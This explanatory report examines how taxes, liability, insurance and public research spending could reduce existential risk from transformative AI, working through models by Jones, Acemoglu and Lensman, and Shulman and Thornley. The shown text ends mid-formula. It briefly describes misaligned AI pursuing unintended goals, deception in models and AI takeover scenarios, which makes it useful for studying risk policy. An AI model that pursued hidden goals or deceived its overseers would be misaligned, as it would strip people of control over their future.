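# Economic policy tools and existential risk from transformative AI

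## The economic tools and the assumptions behind them

Governments use taxes, liability law, insurance and public spending to manage activities that earn money for some people and endanger others, such as burning coal and running nuclear power stations. Economists have recently begun to ask whether the same tools could reduce the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or leaves people permanently unable to control their future.

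In this report, transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) traces the term to Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who defined it by the scale and speed of the transition rather than by any technical ability. One of the stricter markers the paper lists is growth in real output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the average of the industrial age. The economic argument requires only that the machines be valuable enough that several companies will spend heavily to build them first, and powerful enough to do great damage if something goes wrong.

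Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats the danger as an "absorbing" loss of human control, meaning one that cannot be reversed. In his account, the loss comes from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. He assumes that as models improve, misalignment becomes more likely and the models become harder to contain.

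A catastrophe short of extinction leaves people, courts and governments able to respond. After a cyberattack that brought down a country's power grid, or an engineered virus that killed millions, victims could sue, insurers could pay and parliaments could change the law. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* made a similar distinction in September 2026 between "crisis risks" and the end of civilisation, and argued that only crisis risks deserve serious worry. Economists designed most of their tools for disasters that society survives, so a tool that works well against a cyberattack may do nothing about extinction.

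The literature is young. Only two years ago, Growiec (2024) was asking in *Existential risk from transformative AI* how to quantify a risk that has never materialised, and whether spending on it was fair to today's poor. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held a conference on transformative AI in September 2025. The resulting volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, contains sixteen studies, mostly about growth, markets, jobs and knowledge. Only the last, by Charles Jones, is mainly about existential risk. Agrawal and colleagues note in their introduction that NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, so the volume offers only frameworks.

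In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development and warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*). President Trump rejected the idea because it might forfeit the American lead to China, according to GZERO Media. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a stock-market listing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). AI executives agreed at the White House to voluntary internal controls, outside audits and broader board oversight, which The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) welcomed as a useful start.

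### Why the market supplies too little safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of evidence written for governments, compares the harms of AI to the externalities of pollution and tobacco. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that companies have the least reason to invest in prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

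An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, has a new model ready. Releasing it would earn the company $20 billion and give customers another $15 billion of value beyond what they pay. It also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost outsiders $5 trillion and destroy the company, which is worth $100 billion. The company's own expected loss is $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), well below its $20 billion profit, so it releases the model. For society as a whole, the benefits are $35 billion and the expected loss is $51 billion (1% of $5.1 trillion), so the release makes the world $16 billion worse off on average.

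Now suppose that $4 billion of extra testing would cut the chance of an accident to 0.2%. Society's expected loss falls by about $41 billion, and the tested release leaves society $20.8 billion better off. But the company's own expected loss falls by only $0.8 billion, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them even though it means no harm and judges the odds correctly.

The risk of extinction gives a developer's owners and staff some reason for care, because they would die too. But that reason covers only their own lives, not the other eight billion, and competition can cancel even that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can). In the model, a catastrophe hits every racer equally, so each faces the same danger whether it moves now or waits,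 and making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the related result that, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Both results are about stylised firms, but Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the same problem among real developers, who were worried but afraid to slow down because rivals could forge ahead.

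Safety knowledge is close to a public good, something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily charge for. If one company discovers how to detect deception in a model, its competitors can copy the method, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do the research. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument about invention in general in 1962. *Position* (2025), a proposal to make leading AI companies release small versions of their models to outside researchers, applies it to safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the large upfront costs of such research give companies another reason to wait.

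Markets reward some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's examples are toxicity, malicious use and misinformation. A customer may well notice a toxic chatbot and switch to another, but has no comparable way to notice that a product has raised the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point.

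### The tools

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to outsiders, and is meant to make the company pay for that harm. In the example, a tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders would be $50 billion for the untested release and $10 billion for the tested one. The company would lose $31 billion on the untested release but earn $5.8 billion on the tested one, so it would test and release. This is also the first best here, the outcome a fully informed planner with every policy tool available would choose. Real proposals need something easier to tax than expected harm. One candidate is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

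A quantity limit addresses the same externality by fixing an amount instead of a price. A government might cap the compute used for research, require a waiting period before release, or cap the hazard rate, which is the chance that a disaster happens in the next month or year if one has not happened already. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly risk ceiling and minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. A limit suits a regulator who knows roughly how much danger is acceptable but cannot predict how companies will respond to a tax.

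Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and that prospect is supposed to make it careful beforehand. Its advantage is that no official has to estimate the danger in advance. A Washington Post editorial quoted in The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* argued that lawsuits and ruinous damages should be enough. The columnist Ezra Klein answered that punishing those responsible will not help if AI runs amok. Liability can also fail in much less extreme cases, because a company may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could order and so is not fully deterred by them. The developer in the example would already lose its whole $100 billion in an accident, so a court order for $5 trillion puts only its $20 billion profit at additional risk. That adds an average loss of $0.2 billion, which is too little to make the company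 test before release.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy for that shortfall. If the developer must hold $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium is $10 billion for the untested release and $2 billion for the tested one, so testing becomes the more profitable choice. This works only if the insurer checks whether the developer has tested. An insurer that charged everyone the same would create moral hazard, where the company takes less care because someone else bears the loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore calls for standard incident reports and auditable records of what AI systems did, to give insurers a basis for setting premiums. It is also doubtful that anyone would sell so much cover. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is why there are proposals for a government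 backstop, a public promise to cover losses above what private insurers will bear.

Public spending addresses the undersupply of safety knowledge by funding research that no company would fund alone and making the results available to all. How much to spend depends on society's willingness to pay (the most it would give up for a given reduction in risk) and on safety productivity (how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk). Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. However, more productive safety research may not reduce risk proportionally. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), racing companies respond to it by raising the share of compute they devote to making models more capable from 50% to 61%,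 which offsets part of the gain.

Revenue-raising and redistributive taxes instead respond to the prospect that AI replaces human labour, so that most people lose their wages and governments lose the income taxes they depend on. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, Korinek and Lockwood suggest in the NBER volume that governments first shift taxes from labour to consumption, and later tax autonomous AI systems directly. A good revenue tax changes behaviour as little as possible, whereas a Pigouvian tax works only if it changes behaviour. "A tax on compute" could describe either, but a rate that suits one aim will usually be wrong for the other.

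### Six shared assumptions

Each of these tools has worked somewhere, under conditions that economists rarely need to state. The six conditions below matter more for some tools than for others.

1. Someone survives to pay and to be paid. Liability depends on this completely, since a court can award damages only after the harm. A company pays its insurance premium in advance, but the insurer bases that premium on the claims it expects to pay, and nobody files a claim after extinction. Taxes, limits and research spending act beforehand and do not need it in the same way.

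2. The harm has a value at the margin. A Pigouvian tax requires a figure for the damage from one more unit of an activity, and a spending decision requires a price for lives. Officials use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, which is about the figure in US practice. It describes small risks to individuals in a world that carries on. Nobody's behaviour reveals a price for the death of everyone at once, or for all the generations that would never follow.

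3. People know the probabilities and agree on them. The example above began with a 1% chance of an accident, and every later number depended on it. For extinction there is no record to consult. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The Korea Times replies that such scenarios are far from an expert consensus, and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* distrusts the apparent precision of the estimates. Economists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. Gan runs his model with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and again with 25%, and describes his results as a scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimated probabilities.

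4. Losses come as many independent cases. An insurer of 100,000 houses can predict its yearly bill for fires quite well, because one fire rarely causes another across town. AI losses could arrive together. A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that one fault can spread through all of them; even separately developed models may share weaknesses. Extinction is the extreme version, a single event that hits every policyholder, every insurer and the government backstop on the same day.

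5. A government can observe what developers do and enforce its rules. Large stocks of chips are fairly easy to detect and count. It is much harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, as Gan notes, and a rule that favours one over the other invites relabelling. Developers can also move to another country, or cause harm in one. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) takes up the hardest case, in which an AI is so strong that no third party can enforce a contract against it. All six tools need some enforcement, though a government can fund research without inspecting a single data centre.

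6. Mistakes are reversible. Governments usually set a tax or a safety standard by guesswork and adjust it as evidence comes in, and courts develop liability law one case at a time. That takes years, while the most capable AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. A government that sets a carbon tax too low can raise it later and accept the damage done in between. If a government sets a tax on AI too low and the result is extinction, nobody is left to raise it, so any learning has to come from smaller accidents that happen first.

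## Public spending on safety: how large a budget can be justified

A government that funds safety research must decide how much to spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has made the most explicit attempt to calculate an amount. His model gives a figure of at least 1% of GDP a year and is short enough to follow step by step.

Jones starts from Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit that risk. At the usual value of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but the spending protects all the years a person has left. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. This figure assumes the whole risk is removed, and research may remove only some of it.

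### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, one representative person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys a remaining life worth V, discounted by a factor β because it lies in the future. The person therefore maximises

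u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

It pays to move money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in both uses. This gives the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c and writing s for the share of income that goes to safety gives

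s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes a risk of 1% and suggests 0.01 as a cautious elasticity, so a budget 1% larger would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption per person of $56,000. Multiplying these figures (0.01 × 1% × 180) suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP.

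This rough figure treats effectiveness and risk as fixed, although both depend on how much people spend. Jones therefore assumes a specific curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The risk is δ₀ with no spending, and unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it. The parameter α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on the problem.

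| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction risk without safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a remaining life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5–20 years |

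Jones discounts the future at 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. He also lowers the value of life, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. After both adjustments it is worth about 120 years' consumption. Finally, he assumes that each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last. At the baseline, the condition for the best budget becomes

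e^(6.9s) = 4.2 × (1 − s)²,

and the two sides are equal when s is 15.8%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Case | Share of GDP each year | Extinction risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
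| One year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective research can lower the optimal budget, because the same work takes less money. The last row also counts one future generation the size of today's population, and values each of those lives at twice as much as the remaining life of an average American alive now.

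Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from the ranges in the first table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The average rose to 18.4% when he included one future generation. When he instead let the initial risk range up to 10%, it rose to 20.7%.

The zeros have a simple explanation. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which means that u′(y) is larger than −δ′(0) × βV. With Jones's curve this becomes, approximately,

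ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where WTP is society's willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. At the baseline, WTP is 0.6 (half of a 1% risk, times 120), so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be nothing.

### A check in dollars

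Jones's baseline answer fails a simple cost-benefit check. Each person would give up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years, or about $88,000 in total, to reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person, well under half the cost.

The formula has mismatched units. It compares the value of a life with one year's consumption, but the person gives up a share of ten years' consumption. Using ten years' consumption for both divides the benefit by ten. The first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget at the baseline is zero. The rough figure of 1.8% also falls by a factor of ten, to 0.18% a year.

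This calculation comes from Jones's conference draft of March 2025. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. The correction applies to that claim too, unless the published calculation uses different units.

With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the correction raises the risk above which spending is justified to about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the corrected formula gives a budget of 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it gives Jones's original 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was at these same levels, 5% or 10% depending on the question, though the estimates were not specifically for the next decade. Counting a single future generation also justifies a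 budget of about 5% of GDP, even at a risk of 1%.

The productivity of research matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. Jones's pessimistic baseline assumes that halving the removable risk would take a whole year's GDP, about $28 trillion for the United States. If $2.8 trillion were enough, the corrected formula would give a budget of about 2% of GDP a year at a risk of 1%. The budget would fall to about 0.5% if $280 billion were enough, and to about 0.09%, or some $24 billion a year, if $28 billion were enough. Very large budgets therefore make sense only when research works but is expensive, because research that hardly works isn't worth funding and research that works well needs little money.

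### A value of life measured on small risks

All these numbers depend on the $10 million figure. Economists get such figures by asking people what they would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, or by observing how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, this cut is often about 1 in 10,000 a year. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

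Willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with risk. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death will not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because hardly anyone has that much. As the payment grows, each further dollar comes out of something people need more. Jones's model allows for this. A linear approximation of his formula gives a baseline budget of 40% of GDP, while the exact solution gives 15.8%. Most of the gap comes from diminishing returns to research, and the rest comes from consumption becoming more valuable as people give it up.

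It is harder to account for the fact that in an extinction everyone dies together. If each person faces a separate 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the expected number of deaths is the same as if there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that everybody dies, so a sum of individual values treats the two cases as equally bad. But in the first case almost everyone survives, and the dead leave behind children and whatever they spent their lives building. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, asked whether human extinction really equals the death of all individuals. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari 2023), are dated 2023 although they respond to the 2025 paper. He also pointed to catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as an extreme concentration of political power, which the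 value of a statistical life does not cover.

The $10 million figure may be too low for a shared risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites research which found that evolution should have made people more averse to risks that strike everyone at once than to equal risks that strike individuals separately. But it also notes that the people deciding whether to build the technology may be unusually willing to gamble. Neither point yields a number. Jones's extra generation is one way to value what extinction destroys beyond the lives of people now alive, but how many generations to count is a moral choice that wage studies cannot settle.

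### What the money would buy

Lashkari found the parallel with Covid thought-provoking but doubted that it carries over to AI. In 2020 people could see the deaths, and they knew what they were giving up to prevent them. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what an "investment" in reducing it would consist of. He also suggested a comparison with climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on climate change, so even Jones's minimum of 1% would roughly match that spending for a danger that is much less understood.

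Actual spending is far lower. The newspaper DT Next put it at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified, which is roughly $85 million a year if the justified amount is 1% of American GDP, or about $280 billion. Shulman and Thornley likewise put spending to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. These totals depend on what counts as safety work, but no plausible definition would account for so large a difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying he cannot give the exact number, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

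This does not mean that the field could use $280 billion next year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. Money can attract more researchers, but they need training and someone able to tell good work from bad. Jones's model has no such limit, because it assumes that a dollar buys the same research however fast the budget grows. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under the post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold) worried that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, noting that people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. This is one person's opinion, but Jones's model excludes the possibility by assuming that more spending never increases the risk.

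Safety spending may also be impossible to separate from the pace of AI development. Jones takes income, including any gains from AI, as given and asks only how much of it to spend on safety. Lashkari observed that most of the safety measures experts propose would also affect development. Delaying a release by a year for extra testing, for example, might add little to salary costs but lose large benefits, and a research budget would not include that loss. If companies respond to better safety research by racing harder, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, public spending on that research would improve safety less than intended.

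Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but points out that he does not say what body would do the spending. She suggests that a natural extension is for each national government to contribute in proportion to its GDP. Governments have a reason to hold back, though, because a country that funds research pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. Jones ends by asking whether to tax AI chips to pay for the research.

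### How much risk to accept for growth

If safety and speed are linked, a government needs to know how much risk the benefits of AI justify. Jones (2024) addressed this question in *The AI Dilemma* before he turned to budgets. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction (as described in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the paper). A planner decides how many years to run AI before switching it off for good.

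One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of the value of life at risk, so the planner should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). In the United States today it is worth about six times. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while being alive matters as much as ever. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

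| Curvature | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2.4% |

The paper became known for the case in the first row, in which the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for the 55-fold increase. Markus Academy (2023), a summary of Jones's seminar on the paper, compares that increase to the growth of the past 2,000 years. The other two rows follow from the same rule, with the same technology and the same danger, but the results differ enormously.

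At a curvature of 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an explanation for non-economists, puts this ceiling just below 7 times current annual consumption at a curvature of 2, and below 6.5 at a curvature of 3. A year of life is already worth 6 on the same scale, so even infinite wealth would justify a one-time existential risk of at most about 14% at a curvature of 2, or 8% at a curvature of 3. This is why Jones finds that his cautious results hold even if AI leads to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosive.

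The evidence on curvature does not clearly favour caution. Lashkari pointed out that in studies of how the value of life changes with income, it rises between half as fast as income and equally fast. In Jones's framework this implies a curvature of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At any value in that range, a year of life never becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, and the planner never switches AI off, even though extinction is then certain to come eventually. It would be rash to base policy on that result, because the studies compare incomes that people actually have and are little guide to how anyone would value life at 55 times today's consumption. But they do show that a planner cannot simply assume that a curvature of 2 is realistic.

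A larger extinction risk can be worth accepting if AI helps people live longer. A longer life is the same kind of good as avoiding extinction, so its value does not fall as people get richer. Suppose people face a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year. A steady life is then worth 50 years of well-being (1 divided by 0.02). If AI halves the death rate, it is worth about 67 years (1 divided by 0.015). Using the AI is then worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 25%, even if nobody becomes any richer. Jones's earlier work found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, a result he calls surprising. Medical progress can offset most of the caution that high curvature creates, at least for people who count only their own lives.

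Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions. They compare a world without an AI takeover, growing at 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over decision-making and growth accelerates, but humanity may go extinct immediately. With growth of 30% after the takeover and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 2, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. If AI were instead certain to destroy humanity at some later date, the planner would accept the takeover, at the same discount and growth rates, only if extinction were at least 379 years away.

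The acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 comes mostly from an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum needed for survival, and their tables imply that initial consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in their calculation raises the acceptable risk to about 8%. At a curvature of 1, their assumption makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption, much closer to Jones's value.

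They also estimate what a planner would pay for safety, using a curvature of 1. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This figure is a willingness to pay for perfect safety, not a budget, because it leaves out how much safety each dollar buys. For this reason, Jones, in his work on budgets, multiplies willingness to pay by the effectiveness of the spending. The 87.5% shows how much is at stake, but a finance ministry cannot use it to judge whether its next $10 billion would be well spent.

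### The case without future generations

Much of the earlier argument for spending on extinction risks came from longtermists, who give great weight to the people who might live in the far future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments do not need that premise and should not use it. If the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk, but no democratic government could impose such sacrifices and stay in office. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, would justify much more spending than now.

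Their calculation covers nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this for ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion, which is more than the package costs. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

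This calculation avoids some of the problems in Jones's. The change in each person's risk is about 5 in 10,000, not far from the changes economists have used to measure the value of life. The package also consists of actual projects, such as prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it, or $1 billion a year. This is more than ten times current spending, yet less than 1/200 of Jones's 1% of GDP. To break even, the AI part would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 1.5 chances in 100,000. The calculation strongly supports a modest increase, but it doesn't show whether a budget in the hundreds of billions is justified.

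The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley admit that they lack the space to defend this figure in full. They ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The package would fail the test if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, and no official could verify whether it is. Their argument is stronger for pandemics. Diseases about as damaging as Covid appear roughly once a century, and preventing those would justify the pandemic measures even if nothing worse ever happened. AI has no comparable record, so the case for the AI measures depends entirely on judgment about an event that has never occurred.

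They also claim that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. They argue that the best measures are justified under both approaches and that each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but halving the other as well cuts it by only a further quarter of a point. They would let citizens decide whether to fund projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges in which survivors could rebuild. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion.

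The most serious reply is that a government that counts only people now alive may also accept far too much danger on their behalf. The reasoning behind Shulman and Thornley's package also leads Jones's planner to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for great wealth, and it makes a risk of up to 25% acceptable if AI halves the death rate. It counts the wealth and extra years that present people would enjoy, but leaves out the future people who would lose everything if the gamble failed. Counting future people also changes the budget. At a 1% risk, the corrected version of Jones's model supports no spending when it leaves them out and about 5% of GDP when it includes a single generation. Shulman and Thornley would answer that citizens can add what they are willing to pay for their descendants' sake. But that protects future generations only as far as present voters care about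 them, and voters who expect AI to cure their own diseases have a strong reason to take the gamble.

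## Taxing adoption and release while the danger is still unknown

The planner in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* knows from the start how risky AI is and decides only once how long to run it. Real governments know less, but they can learn over time and revise their policies. A government that fears a new technology could tax it to slow its spread, then lower the tax if the evidence is reassuring.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out when it makes sense to tax adoption and release before the danger is known. Their model, which they call a first step, supports a very slow rollout. Other economists have reached quite different conclusions by changing its assumptions about how people learn or whether they agree on the odds.

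### Waiting for evidence

The model economy has many sectors, which might be banking, schools or transport. Each starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may also carry a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster strikes at some unknown date, and from then on every sector using the new technology suffers damages at least as large as the sector's entire output. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but damages continue indefinitely in those that can't. Acemoglu and Lensman mention language models in schools as an example of use that may be hard to reverse, because the models might stay even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

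Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is mildly good news. Suppose people start with a 20% belief that one is coming, and that a coming disaster would arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 have a disaster on the way. Within ten years it strikes in about 126 of them. That leaves 74 dangerous worlds that still look safe, alongside the 800 that really are safe. After ten quiet years, the chance that a disaster is still coming is therefore 74 out of 874, or about 8%. The general formula is

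μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the starting belief, λ is the arrival rate and t is the number of quiet years.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − h) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g)].

N is a sector's output with the new technology, which grows at rate g, O is its output with the old technology, which grows at rate h, and r is the discount rate. μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back, where η is the chance that it cannot switch back. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's losses over all future years, which are the output the old technology would have produced plus damages of δ times the new output. When δ is above 1, the damages exceed the new output.

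In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the two technologies start out equally productive. The old one improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the best path takes almost 60. Solving the condition for individual sectors gives these dates:

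| Damages, as a multiple of the sector's output | Best time to switch if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Best time to switch if it grows 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 years | 9 years |
| 3 | 35 years | 48 years |
| 5 | 43 years | 59 years |

In the middle row at 2.6% growth, the new technology produces 13% more than the old one after 20 quiet years, but the expected loss from using it for another year equals 44% of a year's output, so the sector should wait. After 35 years the gain has risen to about 23% and the expected loss has fallen to the same level, so the sector can switch. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because the most dangerous sectors have to wait until people are nearly certain that no disaster is coming.

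A better technology should spread more slowly because its damages grow along with its capabilities. At 2.6% growth, the present value of an endless stream of damages is about 71 times the first year's damages (1 divided by 0.014). At 3.8% growth, it is 500 times (1 divided by 0.002). The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, so losing a few years of them matters little compared with the total. The least dangerous sectors are an exception. Their damages only just cancel their output, so faster growth adds nothing to the loss, and they switch sooner because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

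This result disappears if damages stay fixed as the technology improves. When Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the example with fixed damages in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth speeds up adoption. The whole rollout is also much quicker. They argue that growing damages are the more natural assumption for many feared AI harms, since a model that writes better can also produce better disinformation. Even with growing damages, faster growth speeds up adoption in any sector where damages are smaller than output.

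### A separate tax for each sector

A private company bears only part of the damages, so it weighs the same gain against a smaller loss and switches too early. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that companies in a sector with damages of 5 times output bear only about 2.2 times output. At 2.6% growth, those companies would switch after about 31 years instead of 43.

The tax that corrects this equals the expected damages that the company ignores:

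tax = μλη × (δ − γ)N/(r − g),

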